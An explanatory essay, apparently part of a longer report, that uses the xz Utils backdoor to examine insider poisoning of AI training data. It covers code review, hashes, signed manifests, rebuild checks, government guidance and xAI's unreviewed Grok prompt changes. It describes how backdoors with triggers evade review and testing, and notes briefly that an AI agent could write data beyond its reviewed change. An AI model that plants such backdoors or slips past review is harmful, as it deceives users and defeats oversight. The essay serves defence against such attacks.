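xz Utils is a set of free compression tools for Linux and other systems. Its maintainer, Lasse Collin, ran the project as an unpaid hobby. In February 2024, a co-maintainer using the name "Jia Tan" published a version with a backdoor. On several Linux systems, the SSH server, which accepts remote logins, loads the xz library liblzma. The backdoor would have let someone with the attacker's secret key run commands on those systems without logging in. Everyone else would have seen a working login program, much as users of a backdoored model see normal answers until the trigger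 appears. CIRCL's *CVE-2024-3094 (GCVE-0-2024-3094)* (2024) lists the vulnerability's severity as 10 out of 10.

### From first patch to release rights

Jia Tan began as a stranger and became an insider only when Collin granted access. The dates in the table come from Cox (2024), *Timeline of the xz open source attack*.

| Date | What happened | What Jia Tan gained |
|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | Jia Tan sent a first small patch to the mailing list | Nothing that any member of the public lacked |
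| April to June 2022 | Two unknown people pressed Collin to hand over the project | A promise of a bigger role |
| December 2022 | Jia Tan merged changes directly | The right to change the source code |
| March 2023 | Jia Tan built and published a release | Control over what users download |
| January 2024 | Jia Tan moved the project's web page | Control over the page |
| February 2024 | Jia Tan added the malicious files and published version 5.6.0 | A route into other people's machines |

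Two people writing as "Jigar Kumar" and "Dennis Ens" pressed Collin, complaining that patches were waiting too long, although he had accepted four of Jia Tan's before the first complaint. Collin replied that he had limited capacity and that Jia Tan might take on more of the work. Cox thinks both identities were probably fake, since many of the email addresses involved appear nowhere else online, not even in leaked data.

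Jia Tan's contributions were mostly genuine. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) counts over 500 patches across several projects. After the attack, Collin reviewed the xz changes one by one. His notes for the Tukaani Project mark most of them as sound, often after small corrections, and date the first change that prepared for the backdoor to January 2024. Cox points to possible groundwork in mid-2023, when a different contributor, otherwise unknown, supplied a speed improvement that the backdoor later relied on. That change could have been innocent.

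According to *xz backdoor* (Collin, 2024), removing the malicious files from the project's history would have meant dropping only eight changes. Anyone who judged Jia Tan by past work would have found a diligent maintainer.

### Why source review missed it

The backdoor had two parts, and neither worked without the other. Jia Tan hid most of the malicious code in two binary files in a folder of test inputs. Compression software needs damaged and unusual files to test against. According to a note in the folder, written long before Jia Tan arrived, people had made many of the test files by hand, and no more readable source existed. Cox's companion post, *The xz attack shell script* (2024), calls this "a fact of life" for such software.

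The second part was a build script, one of the files that control how source code becomes a working program. During the build, it extracted the hidden code and added it to the library. Jia Tan put this script only in the release archives, the packaged downloads that Linux distributions use to build their own copies, and not in the public repository, where other developers could follow each change.

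A reviewer reading the repository would therefore have seen some new test files and nothing that activated them. An extra script in the release archive wouldn't have looked suspicious, because these archives normally contain build files that the repository lacks. Someone who compared the script with the standard version would have seen plausible edits, including a newer copyright date. Jia Tan had also signed the archives, as maintainers do. *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026) points out that a signature check at installation would have passed, because the signature was genuine.

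Accounts differ on whether the project's own tests used the malicious files. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, said that no test in version 5.6.0 used them. Collin wrote in his notes that the test program automatically picks up every file in the folder. If Collin is right, the tests ran on the malicious files without flagging a problem.

One malicious change, a stray character in a build file, was visible in the repository. It stopped the build from detecting a security feature that restricts what the xz program can do. Collin is recorded as the committer, and Cox thinks Collin probably overlooked the typo. Reviewers can therefore miss sabotage even when they have the right file open.

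### How Andres Freund found it

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, had no role in xz or in the login software. He explains in the podcast Oxide and Friends (2024) that he was checking whether a colleague's change slowed the database by 1% or 2%, a difference small enough to show up only on an otherwise idle machine. He noticed that the login program was using a surprising amount of processor time to reject the login attempts that internet scanners constantly make. Using a profiler, a tool that shows where a program spends its time, he traced the problem to liblzma, which should have had no part in a login.

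Weeks earlier, his automated database tests had begun to report a memory error in the same library. In The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Behind the Scenes of the XZ vuln* (2024), he says he couldn't work out the disguised build process then. He was short of time, so he suppressed the warning and hoped a new version would fix the error. He isn't sure he would have solved the later problem without having seen this one.

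Andres Freund noticed high processor use before he measured the login delay, although in a popular version of the story the delay alerted him. A failed login took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3, which gave him a quick way to tell whether the backdoor was active. He needed one because the backdoor switched itself off under some debugging tools and when he started the login program by hand. The problem also vanished when he built xz from the contents of the public repository, so at first he suspected Debian, the Linux distribution he was using.

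Freund reported the backdoor privately on 27 or 28 March 2024 (the vulnerability record and Cox's timeline differ by a day) and publicly on 29 March. By then, the malicious versions had been available for nearly five weeks. They had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora and, according to Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor* (2024), were only weeks from reaching the main Debian and Red Hat systems.

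### How much of this was luck?

Freund wrote in a comment under *A backdoor in xz* (2024), posted on the day of the disclosure, that the discovery "required a lot of coincidences". He was running a test version of Debian on a quiet machine, and his database tests happened to catch the memory error. He had also turned off a feature that briefly speeds up the processor, which made the bursts of activity longer and easier to see.

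The attackers' haste may have made the backdoor easier to find. Since January, developers had been discussing a change that would stop the login program from loading liblzma. Freund suspects the prospect of this change forced the attackers to act before they had made the backdoor fast enough to go unnoticed. If so, developers who were working to remove unnecessary code as a precaution helped expose the backdoor without knowing of any threat.

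The discovery was only partly luck, though. Testers of Red Hat's distributions began seeing memory errors from the backdoor on 4 March, and Jia Tan published a repaired version five days later. Other people therefore had a clue they might eventually have followed up. The precautionary change, which its developers merged on 5 March, would also have closed this route into future systems. But the backdoor could have spread widely before an investigation or the change stopped it, and we can't estimate from one failed attack how many others have succeeded.

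### What carries over to training data

In a conference talk, Magill, of the software company Sonatype, connects the xz attack with training-data poisoning. The two have much in common, including the role of earned trust. Jia Tan worked on xz for nearly 28 months before adding the malicious files. An employee of a model developer might not need to wait that long, because a job in data engineering can come with the necessary access, and the ByteDance case suggests that even an intern may have enough access to disrupt training. In both settings, someone with a long record of useful work has shown competence but may still be preparing an attack.

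Jia Tan also gained influence over where warnings went. Bug reports sent to the project's address were forwarded to both maintainers, and Jia Tan arranged to receive the bugs found by Google's automated testing service. In a training pipeline, an engineer who owns both a dataset and its quality checks could similarly explain away an odd result before anyone else saw it.

Reviewers couldn't read the xz test files because they were binary, and a training corpus is too large to read. People expect strange content in both and rarely examine individual items. A page of random characters is no more surprising in web text than a corrupt file is in a folder of compression tests. Unlike the xz files, trigger documents are legible, so a person who opened one might recognise it. But the most effective ones in Hu and colleagues' experiments looked like ordinary technical prose, so a reader would have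 little reason to suspect them.

The closest parallel between the xz backdoor and an attack on training data is that the files people review can differ from the files they use. Anyone could inspect the xz repository, but the distributions built their copies from archives that Jia Tan had packed. In a training pipeline, colleagues might approve the source list, the filter code and the mixture weights, while the model trains on the pipeline's output files. Someone who can write to those files can add documents without changing anything the reviewers approved. Rebuilding the xz archive from the repository and comparing the two could have exposed the extra script. The next section considers whether a similar check could work for data.

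Freund's clean build from the repository and training on Clarke and colleagues' poisoned file alone were both misleading, because each test left out something the backdoor needed. A developer should therefore test the finished combination as well as its parts.

### Where the comparison fails

Freund found the backdoor because it used extra computation and caused errors. A backdoor in a model's weights needn't do either. A standard language model performs the same operations for each token whatever its weights are, so a planted behaviour doesn't slow it down. Its test scores may also stay the same, as they did for Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents. An investigator would need some other reason to start looking, such as a user's report of a strange answer.

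Freund was also an outsider who could install the software, watch it run and rebuild it from source. Nobody outside a company can do this with a private corpus and a model that is available only through a website. If the model's weights are public, outsiders can at least study them, but they usually can't see the training data. The developer of a closed model can't count on an outsider to find a backdoor, so its own staff or an auditor with access would have to look for one.

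Once people knew where to look, they could analyze the xz backdoor quickly. The engineer Florian Weimer had extracted the hidden code by the time Freund published his message, and Cox posted a detailed explanation of the malicious script on 2 April. Some details took longer, and in early April Cox had still seen no analysis of how the two malicious versions differed. Investigators of a backdoored model have no comparable script to read. The detection methods described earlier may recover a trigger, but they don't provide a complete list of what the model has learned.

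The damage was also quick to undo. Debian returned to an older version of xz on 28 March, before the public announcement. Red Hat's *CVE-2024-3094* reports that no version of its enterprise system was affected, and the vulnerability record listed no known exploitation as of 2 April. Collin's full review and the clean releases took until 29 May, but users of the main distributions didn't have to wait for them.

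A developer could withdraw a hosted model just as quickly if it had an older one it trusted, but repairing the poisoned model is much harder than repairing xz. Collin could delete the malicious files and build a clean program from what remained. Deleting trigger documents from a corpus doesn't change a model that has already trained on them, and the TrojAI teams found no sure way to remove a backdoor.

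Further training might suppress the behaviour, but the most reliable repair is to retrain from a copy of the model saved before it trained on the poisoned documents. The amount of training to repeat depends on when those documents were first used. With a recipe like Olmo 3's, the developer would have to repeat up to 100 billion tokens and then post-training if the poison entered in mid-training, and could have to repeat almost 6 trillion tokens if it entered early in pretraining. A developer that doesn't know when it entered might have to start from the beginning. The developer would also have to check any other models trained on the poisoned model's output.

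Published weights are even harder to withdraw, because other people keep copies. Even in the xz case, the security company Binarly found the backdoor in at least 35 ready-made software packages on a public download site in August 2025, more than a year after the clean releases.

A laboratory has a clear advantage over the xz project because it knows who its employees are. Collin worked for two years with someone who has never been publicly identified. An employer can check a new recruit's identity and history, and can interview colleagues after an incident. But these checks don't reveal what a person intends, and a state can recruit an employee whose identity and history are genuine.

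The advantage also doesn't extend to contractors whom only a vendor has vetted, or to anyone using a stolen account. Public datasets are the closest parallel to the xz case. A developer that imports one may depend on volunteers it has never met, as the Linux distributions depended on Jia Tan, and its checks on its own staff don't cover them.

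## How does control over data changes compare with code review?

Software companies also employ people who could sabotage a product without help, and their main safeguard is code review, in which a second engineer reads a change before it enters the shared code. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) analysed about 9 million reviewed changes at Google. Google's review tool shows a diff, which marks the lines the author added, deleted or altered. The median change modified 24 lines and had one reviewer, and the median review took under four hours.

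Google says its code review process involves three kinds of approval. Another engineer confirms that the code does what its author claims, an owner of that part of the codebase agrees that it belongs there, and someone trained in the programming language checks the style. One person can give all three, and an author who owns the code and has the language training needs only the first. Automated tests run before the change goes in, and the author must explicitly override any failure. Anyone can later look up who made a change and who approved it, and engineers can restore the old version if the new one causes trouble.

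### What reviewers catch

Google introduced code review to make code readable for other engineers, not to stop insiders. *Code Review at Google* (Söderberg, 2020) lists security and oversight among the benefits the company discovered later. When Sadowski and colleagues asked 44 engineers about a recent review, all called Google's code review valuable in general, but only two said the comments in that review had pointed out a bug.

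Code reviewers usually pay little attention to security. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024) cites research in which only about 1% of review comments addressed it. According to *Security Defect Detection via Code Review* (2023), Braz and colleagues found that asking reviewers to focus on security made them much more likely to find a flaw, while a checklist added no further benefit.

Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, compared 516 reviews that caught a security flaw in Google's Chromium OS with 374 that missed one. They collected the two groups separately, so a catch rate can't be calculated from these counts. Reviewers tended to catch flaws that were visible in a few lines and miss those that required running the code or understanding more of it. They were also less likely to catch a flaw when the change touched more directories.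 Reviewers with more experience missed more flaws.

Most of these flaws were presumably accidents, whereas a saboteur could choose the kinds that reviewers miss. Code review still makes sabotage riskier, because the saboteur has to show a colleague a readable change with a name on it.

### Why data is harder to review

A change that adds a billion tokens to a corpus contains about 750 million words. At ten words a line, that is 75 million lines, or about three million changes of Google's median size. Google's developers made about 20,000 reviewed changes per workday in the study, so at that rate the whole company would need over 150 workdays to review the billion-token change. A full corpus of ten trillion tokens takes up about 40 terabytes.

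A competent reviewer can often work out what a line of code does, but even reading every line of a data change wouldn't show them what the model would learn from it, because a document's effect depends on the rest of the data and on the training settings. The grouped comparison of documents and exposures described earlier is the nearest practical equivalent to a diff.

A developer can easily require a second person's approval for data changes, as for code, but an engineer who approves a billion-token dataset mostly judges its description, origin and purpose rather than its contents. The requirement still prevents one person from adding a dataset alone, and it gives investigators a second person to ask.

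Automated tests are weaker for data than for code. Developers can test a program by comparing its output with a known right answer. They can test a dataset for format, language or number of duplicates, but not for what a model will learn from the documents. Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting known malicious samples that the filters ought to catch. If any get through, someone may have tampered with the filters, but catching them all shows only that the filters still work on known kinds of malicious samples.

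Keeping a history is easy for files but harder for individual documents, which pass through many filters and may be rewritten by a model. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording a stable web address and time for each crawled page, the generating model for each synthetic sample, and every filter or transformation applied to the data.

The biggest difference is that a bad data change can be harder to undo than a bad code change. A developer who has kept a copy of the earlier dataset can easily restore it, but a model already trained on the bad version may need retraining. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, add that flaws of this kind may not be detectable in the trained model. Code review can be quick partly because engineers can easily reverse the mistakes it misses. Data review has to happen before training, when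 nobody has yet seen the effects of the change.

### Reviewing the pipeline and reviewing its output

Much of a data pipeline, including the filter programs, source lists, thresholds and mixture weights, is short, readable text that a developer can review like any other code.

Small settings need more attention than they usually get, though. In the Google survey, three engineers said the comments hadn't helped because their changes were small configuration changes, for which review mattered less. But in a training pipeline, changing one number can quadruple how often the model sees every document in a source. A quality classifier is also harder to review than the code that runs it, because its behaviour depends on learned weights. Sadowski and colleagues excluded changes that affected only binary files, so their findings don't apply to files that nobody can read as a diff.

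Reviewing the pipeline code doesn't protect the output files, which is the gap the xz case illustrated. A developer can narrow this gap by letting only the automated pipeline write to final storage. Whoever administers the pipeline's account could still get around this, so the developer also needs a way to check that the output came from the approved code and inputs.

### What hashes, signatures and logs prove

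The basic tool is a cryptographic hash, which changes if anyone alters even one character of a file. A manifest lists the files in a dataset with their hashes. When someone signs the manifest with a private key, anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the list hasn't changed since. Hashing takes little computing power. At one gigabyte per second, a single processor could hash a 40-terabyte corpus in about 11 hours.

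An append-only log records changes in order and makes it hard to rewrite the past. One common design computes a running hash,

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\Vert\, e_i),$$

where $H$ is the hash function, $e_i$ is the new entry, $h_{i-1}$ is the previous running hash and $\Vert$ means joining the two. Altering an old entry changes every later value, so anyone who kept a recent one can detect the alteration. An insider who controls the log could recompute all the values, which is why someone outside the data team should keep copies.

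| Tool | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Content hash | The file is the same as when someone hashed it | Whether the file was clean at that time |
| Signed manifest | Someone with the key approved exactly these files | Whether the files are harmless, and whether the key's owner was the one using it |
| Append-only log | Nobody has altered or removed the recorded changes, if an outsider holds a copy of the hash | Changes that nobody recorded |
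| Two-person approval | Two accounts agreed to the change | Whether both people looked, and whether they were working together |
| Rebuilding from sources | The approved code turns the approved inputs into exactly this output | Poison in the inputs, or a harmful rule in the approved code |
| Bill of materials | What the supplier declares to be in the dataset | Whether the declaration is complete and true |

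A signature therefore shows who approved the data but doesn't show that it is harmless. An insider with permission to sign can put a valid signature on a poisoned dataset, just as Jia Tan signed the backdoored xz archives.

Several software standards combine these tools. One is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry framework for recording how a program was built. At the first of its three build levels, the producer provides a record of the build. At the second, a hosted build service signs the record. At the third, the service also isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key away from the people who write the build steps. A separate track covers source code, and its top level requires two people to review each change.

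For training data, the build would be the run that filters and mixes the documents. Meeting the third level would make it much harder for an engineer to slip in documents during that run, but it wouldn't help with documents already in the inputs.

The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, maintains a tool that signs a model by hashing each of its files, listing the hashes in a manifest and signing the manifest. The same method works for a folder of training data. Customers can use a finished model's signature to check that nobody has swapped the weights since the developer signed them, but a model backdoored before signing would still pass this check.

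A bill of materials lists a product's components. SPDX, a standard format for such lists, has a dataset profile with fields for how the data was collected and processed. If a developer learns that a source was poisoned, they could use these lists to find every dataset and model built from it. The lists depend on honest and complete entries, and a list that names sources but not individual documents wouldn't reveal 250 pages added to a source.

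### Could a developer rebuild its corpus?

The data equivalent of rebuilding the xz archive is to keep hashed copies of the inputs, rerun the approved code on them and compare the output with the files used for training. An added document makes the comparison fail even if it looks innocent, so nobody has to recognise it as poisoned.

This works only if the pipeline gives the same output each time. The developer has to fix every random choice and save the original crawl, because live pages change. Quality classifiers can also give slightly different scores on different hardware, so a few borderline documents may be kept in one run and dropped in another. Model-written text is the hardest to reproduce, since a second run can produce different words from the same prompt. For a mix like Loopie's, the developer would have to hash and sign this text as the models produce it.

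A developer can save work by rebuilding only a sample of the corpus. If it splits the corpus into many pieces and rebuilds a random 1% of them, it has a 92% chance of catching an insider who spread 250 documents over 250 pieces, but only a 1% chance if the documents are all in one piece. For steps that only remove or repeat documents, the developer can check the whole output with less work by confirming that every document has a matching hash in the signed output of the previous step. This would expose anything an insider added after the filters, but detecting an unplanned repeat of an existing document requires comparing the counts as well.

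Developers can't yet check the training run itself as neatly. Banerjee and Aarne point out that training usually doesn't give identical results twice, so auditors who fail to reproduce a model may struggle to rule out tampering. Saving the weights, data batch and other details of every training step would help, but would probably create a major storage problem.

### Government guidance

US, British, Australian and New Zealand agencies recommend many of these tools in joint guidance (NSA, CISA and partner agencies, May 2025). They advise organisations to sign the original data, have each person who revises it sign the new version, and record changes in a signed, append-only database. Each lasting update should be a new entry, so that the old version remains. Before each training run, the organisation should verify the database's certificate. If the check fails, the organisation should abort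 the run and audit the whole database.

The agencies tell organisations to protect data from insiders as soon as it arrives. But they ask for a signature only from the person who made a change, not from a second person. An insider with permission to edit the data could therefore follow the signing rules and still poison it.

The agencies write that provenance information attached to a file doesn't show whether its content is true, and they call filtering web-scale data "a best-effort endeavor". Hashes help less with crawled pages than with curated datasets, because crawled pages have no trusted original to compare them with.

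Some of the advice is poorly suited to backdoors. The agencies suggest countering inaccurate information by adding enough clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples. That may work for false claims without a trigger, but in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning tests, a hundred times as much clean data barely weakened a backdoor. The agencies also suggest that abrupt, dramatic changes in a system's inputs or outputs are a likely sign of an attack, but a backdoor would cause no such change until someone used the trigger. The guidance is mainly for organisations that use AI in daily operations, and it doesn't set out a procedure for approving the data mixture of a new model.

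Banerjee and Aarne say that RAND's report on securing model weights defines security levels for protecting models from theft, but that no framework yet does this for tampering. They want the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to create voluntary security levels for protection against tampering.

### What developers have published

Laws in California and New York require developers of the most advanced models to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from using models internally. Delaney and colleagues note that these laws set no minimum standard for the plan. Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice must describe all their security measures to the EU's AI Office, but this does not make those details public.

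The developers have published mostly general statements about insiders. Delaney and colleagues quote OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as requiring safeguards to be robust to malicious actors, "either internal or external". Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework describes measures for internal uses in which a model might undermine human control. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold for models with "high-stakes sabotage opportunities", and the company's risk reports discuss poisoning of future training data.

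None of these statements specifies who must approve a new dataset, whether a second person must agree to a change in mixture weights, or how the developer checks that a model was trained on the approved files. Anthropic was more specific about model weights when it activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, listing two-person authorisation for access among its controls.

Certificates don't fill the gap. Bodkin and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates covering model development under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. An auditor for this standard checks that management processes exist, but not whether staff understand what they are building.

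Developers may have stronger controls that they keep confidential for the reason given earlier, so outsiders can't tell whether a control is missing or just undisclosed. Delaney and colleagues say that some of their recommendations, particularly those on insider threats, go beyond current industry practice, and that they included them because they see safety gaps.

### Grok's system prompt

In 2025, an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, bypassed its review process and changed the system prompt of its chatbot Grok, not its training data.

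There had been a warning that February, when users found that someone had told Grok to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation (Fortune, 2025). Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation. xAI reversed the change once users pointed it out.

At 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed Grok's prompt again. Newsday (2025) reports that Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when asked about baseball, video games and a streaming service. The next day, xAI said that an employee had made an unauthorised change and circumvented its existing code review process for prompts. It promised extra checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and began publishing Grok's prompts so the public could inspect them.

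xAI hasn't explained how the employee got around the review, and the public account comes almost entirely from the company. Still, the episode shows the difference between a rule that tells employees to get approval and a system that refuses a change without it. A developer can test for this by asking a trusted engineer to try to add a harmless document to a training corpus without approval.

The published prompts were also an unreliable record. That July, Grok posted antisemitic messages, and xAI blamed them partly on a line in the system prompt. Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this line didn't appear in the history of published prompts. He recommended updating the public copy automatically whenever xAI deploys a new prompt. A training data log kept by hand has the same weakness, which is another reason to have the training program write it.

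The May change was far easier to detect and undo than a planted backdoor would be. It affected answers to ordinary questions, users noticed within a day, and xAI only had to edit some text to fix it.

### Delay, and approvals without reading

Google acknowledges that mandatory review slows its engineers, and Banerjee and Aarne expect many of their proposed controls to reduce productivity enough to discourage companies from adopting them. One of their proposals is to divide the work on filters among separate teams so that no insider understands the whole system. But this could make the filters worse, and it concentrates knowledge in the few people who still see everything.

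Data research involves a lot of trial and error, so approval delays could add up. If each of the Olmo 3 team's 80 short runs on mathematics data had waited four hours for approval, one after another, the team would have lost 40 working days. But a developer normally discards its trial models, so it can control experiments loosely and require strict approval only for data that goes into a model it intends to keep. Reviewers would then have far fewer changes to approve and could give each one more attention.

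Approval means little when reviewers get too many requests. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that set out to double their output with AI. Each reviewer ended up with about twice as many changes, automated review soon covered more of them than human review did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that engineers later reversed stayed flat. This is reassuring about ordinary mistakes but not about backdoors, because engineers wouldn't reverse a backdoor they hadn't noticed.

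*On Autopilot?* (2026) found a similar problem in open-source projects, where most changes that people made with AI were closed without explicit review. Reviewers approved such changes faster, and with less scrutiny, when they came from contributors with little ownership of the code than when they came from core members. This would make it easier for an attacker to get a malicious change accepted.

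AI agents also take actions that may never appear in the code under review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. An agent with access to a data store could write documents to it even if its code change looked flawless. If another copy of the same model reviews the change, that review is hardly independent.

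Bodkin and colleagues propose auditing people's understanding as well as their work. Independent auditors would pick a contribution, such as a new dataset, and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, work on it would stop until they could. This would expose approvers who had read nothing, and the prospect of an audit might make approvers read more. It would do less against a malicious author, who may understand the dataset better than anyone. For training data, the auditors should therefore question the second approver separately and ask what that person checked beyond the author's description.
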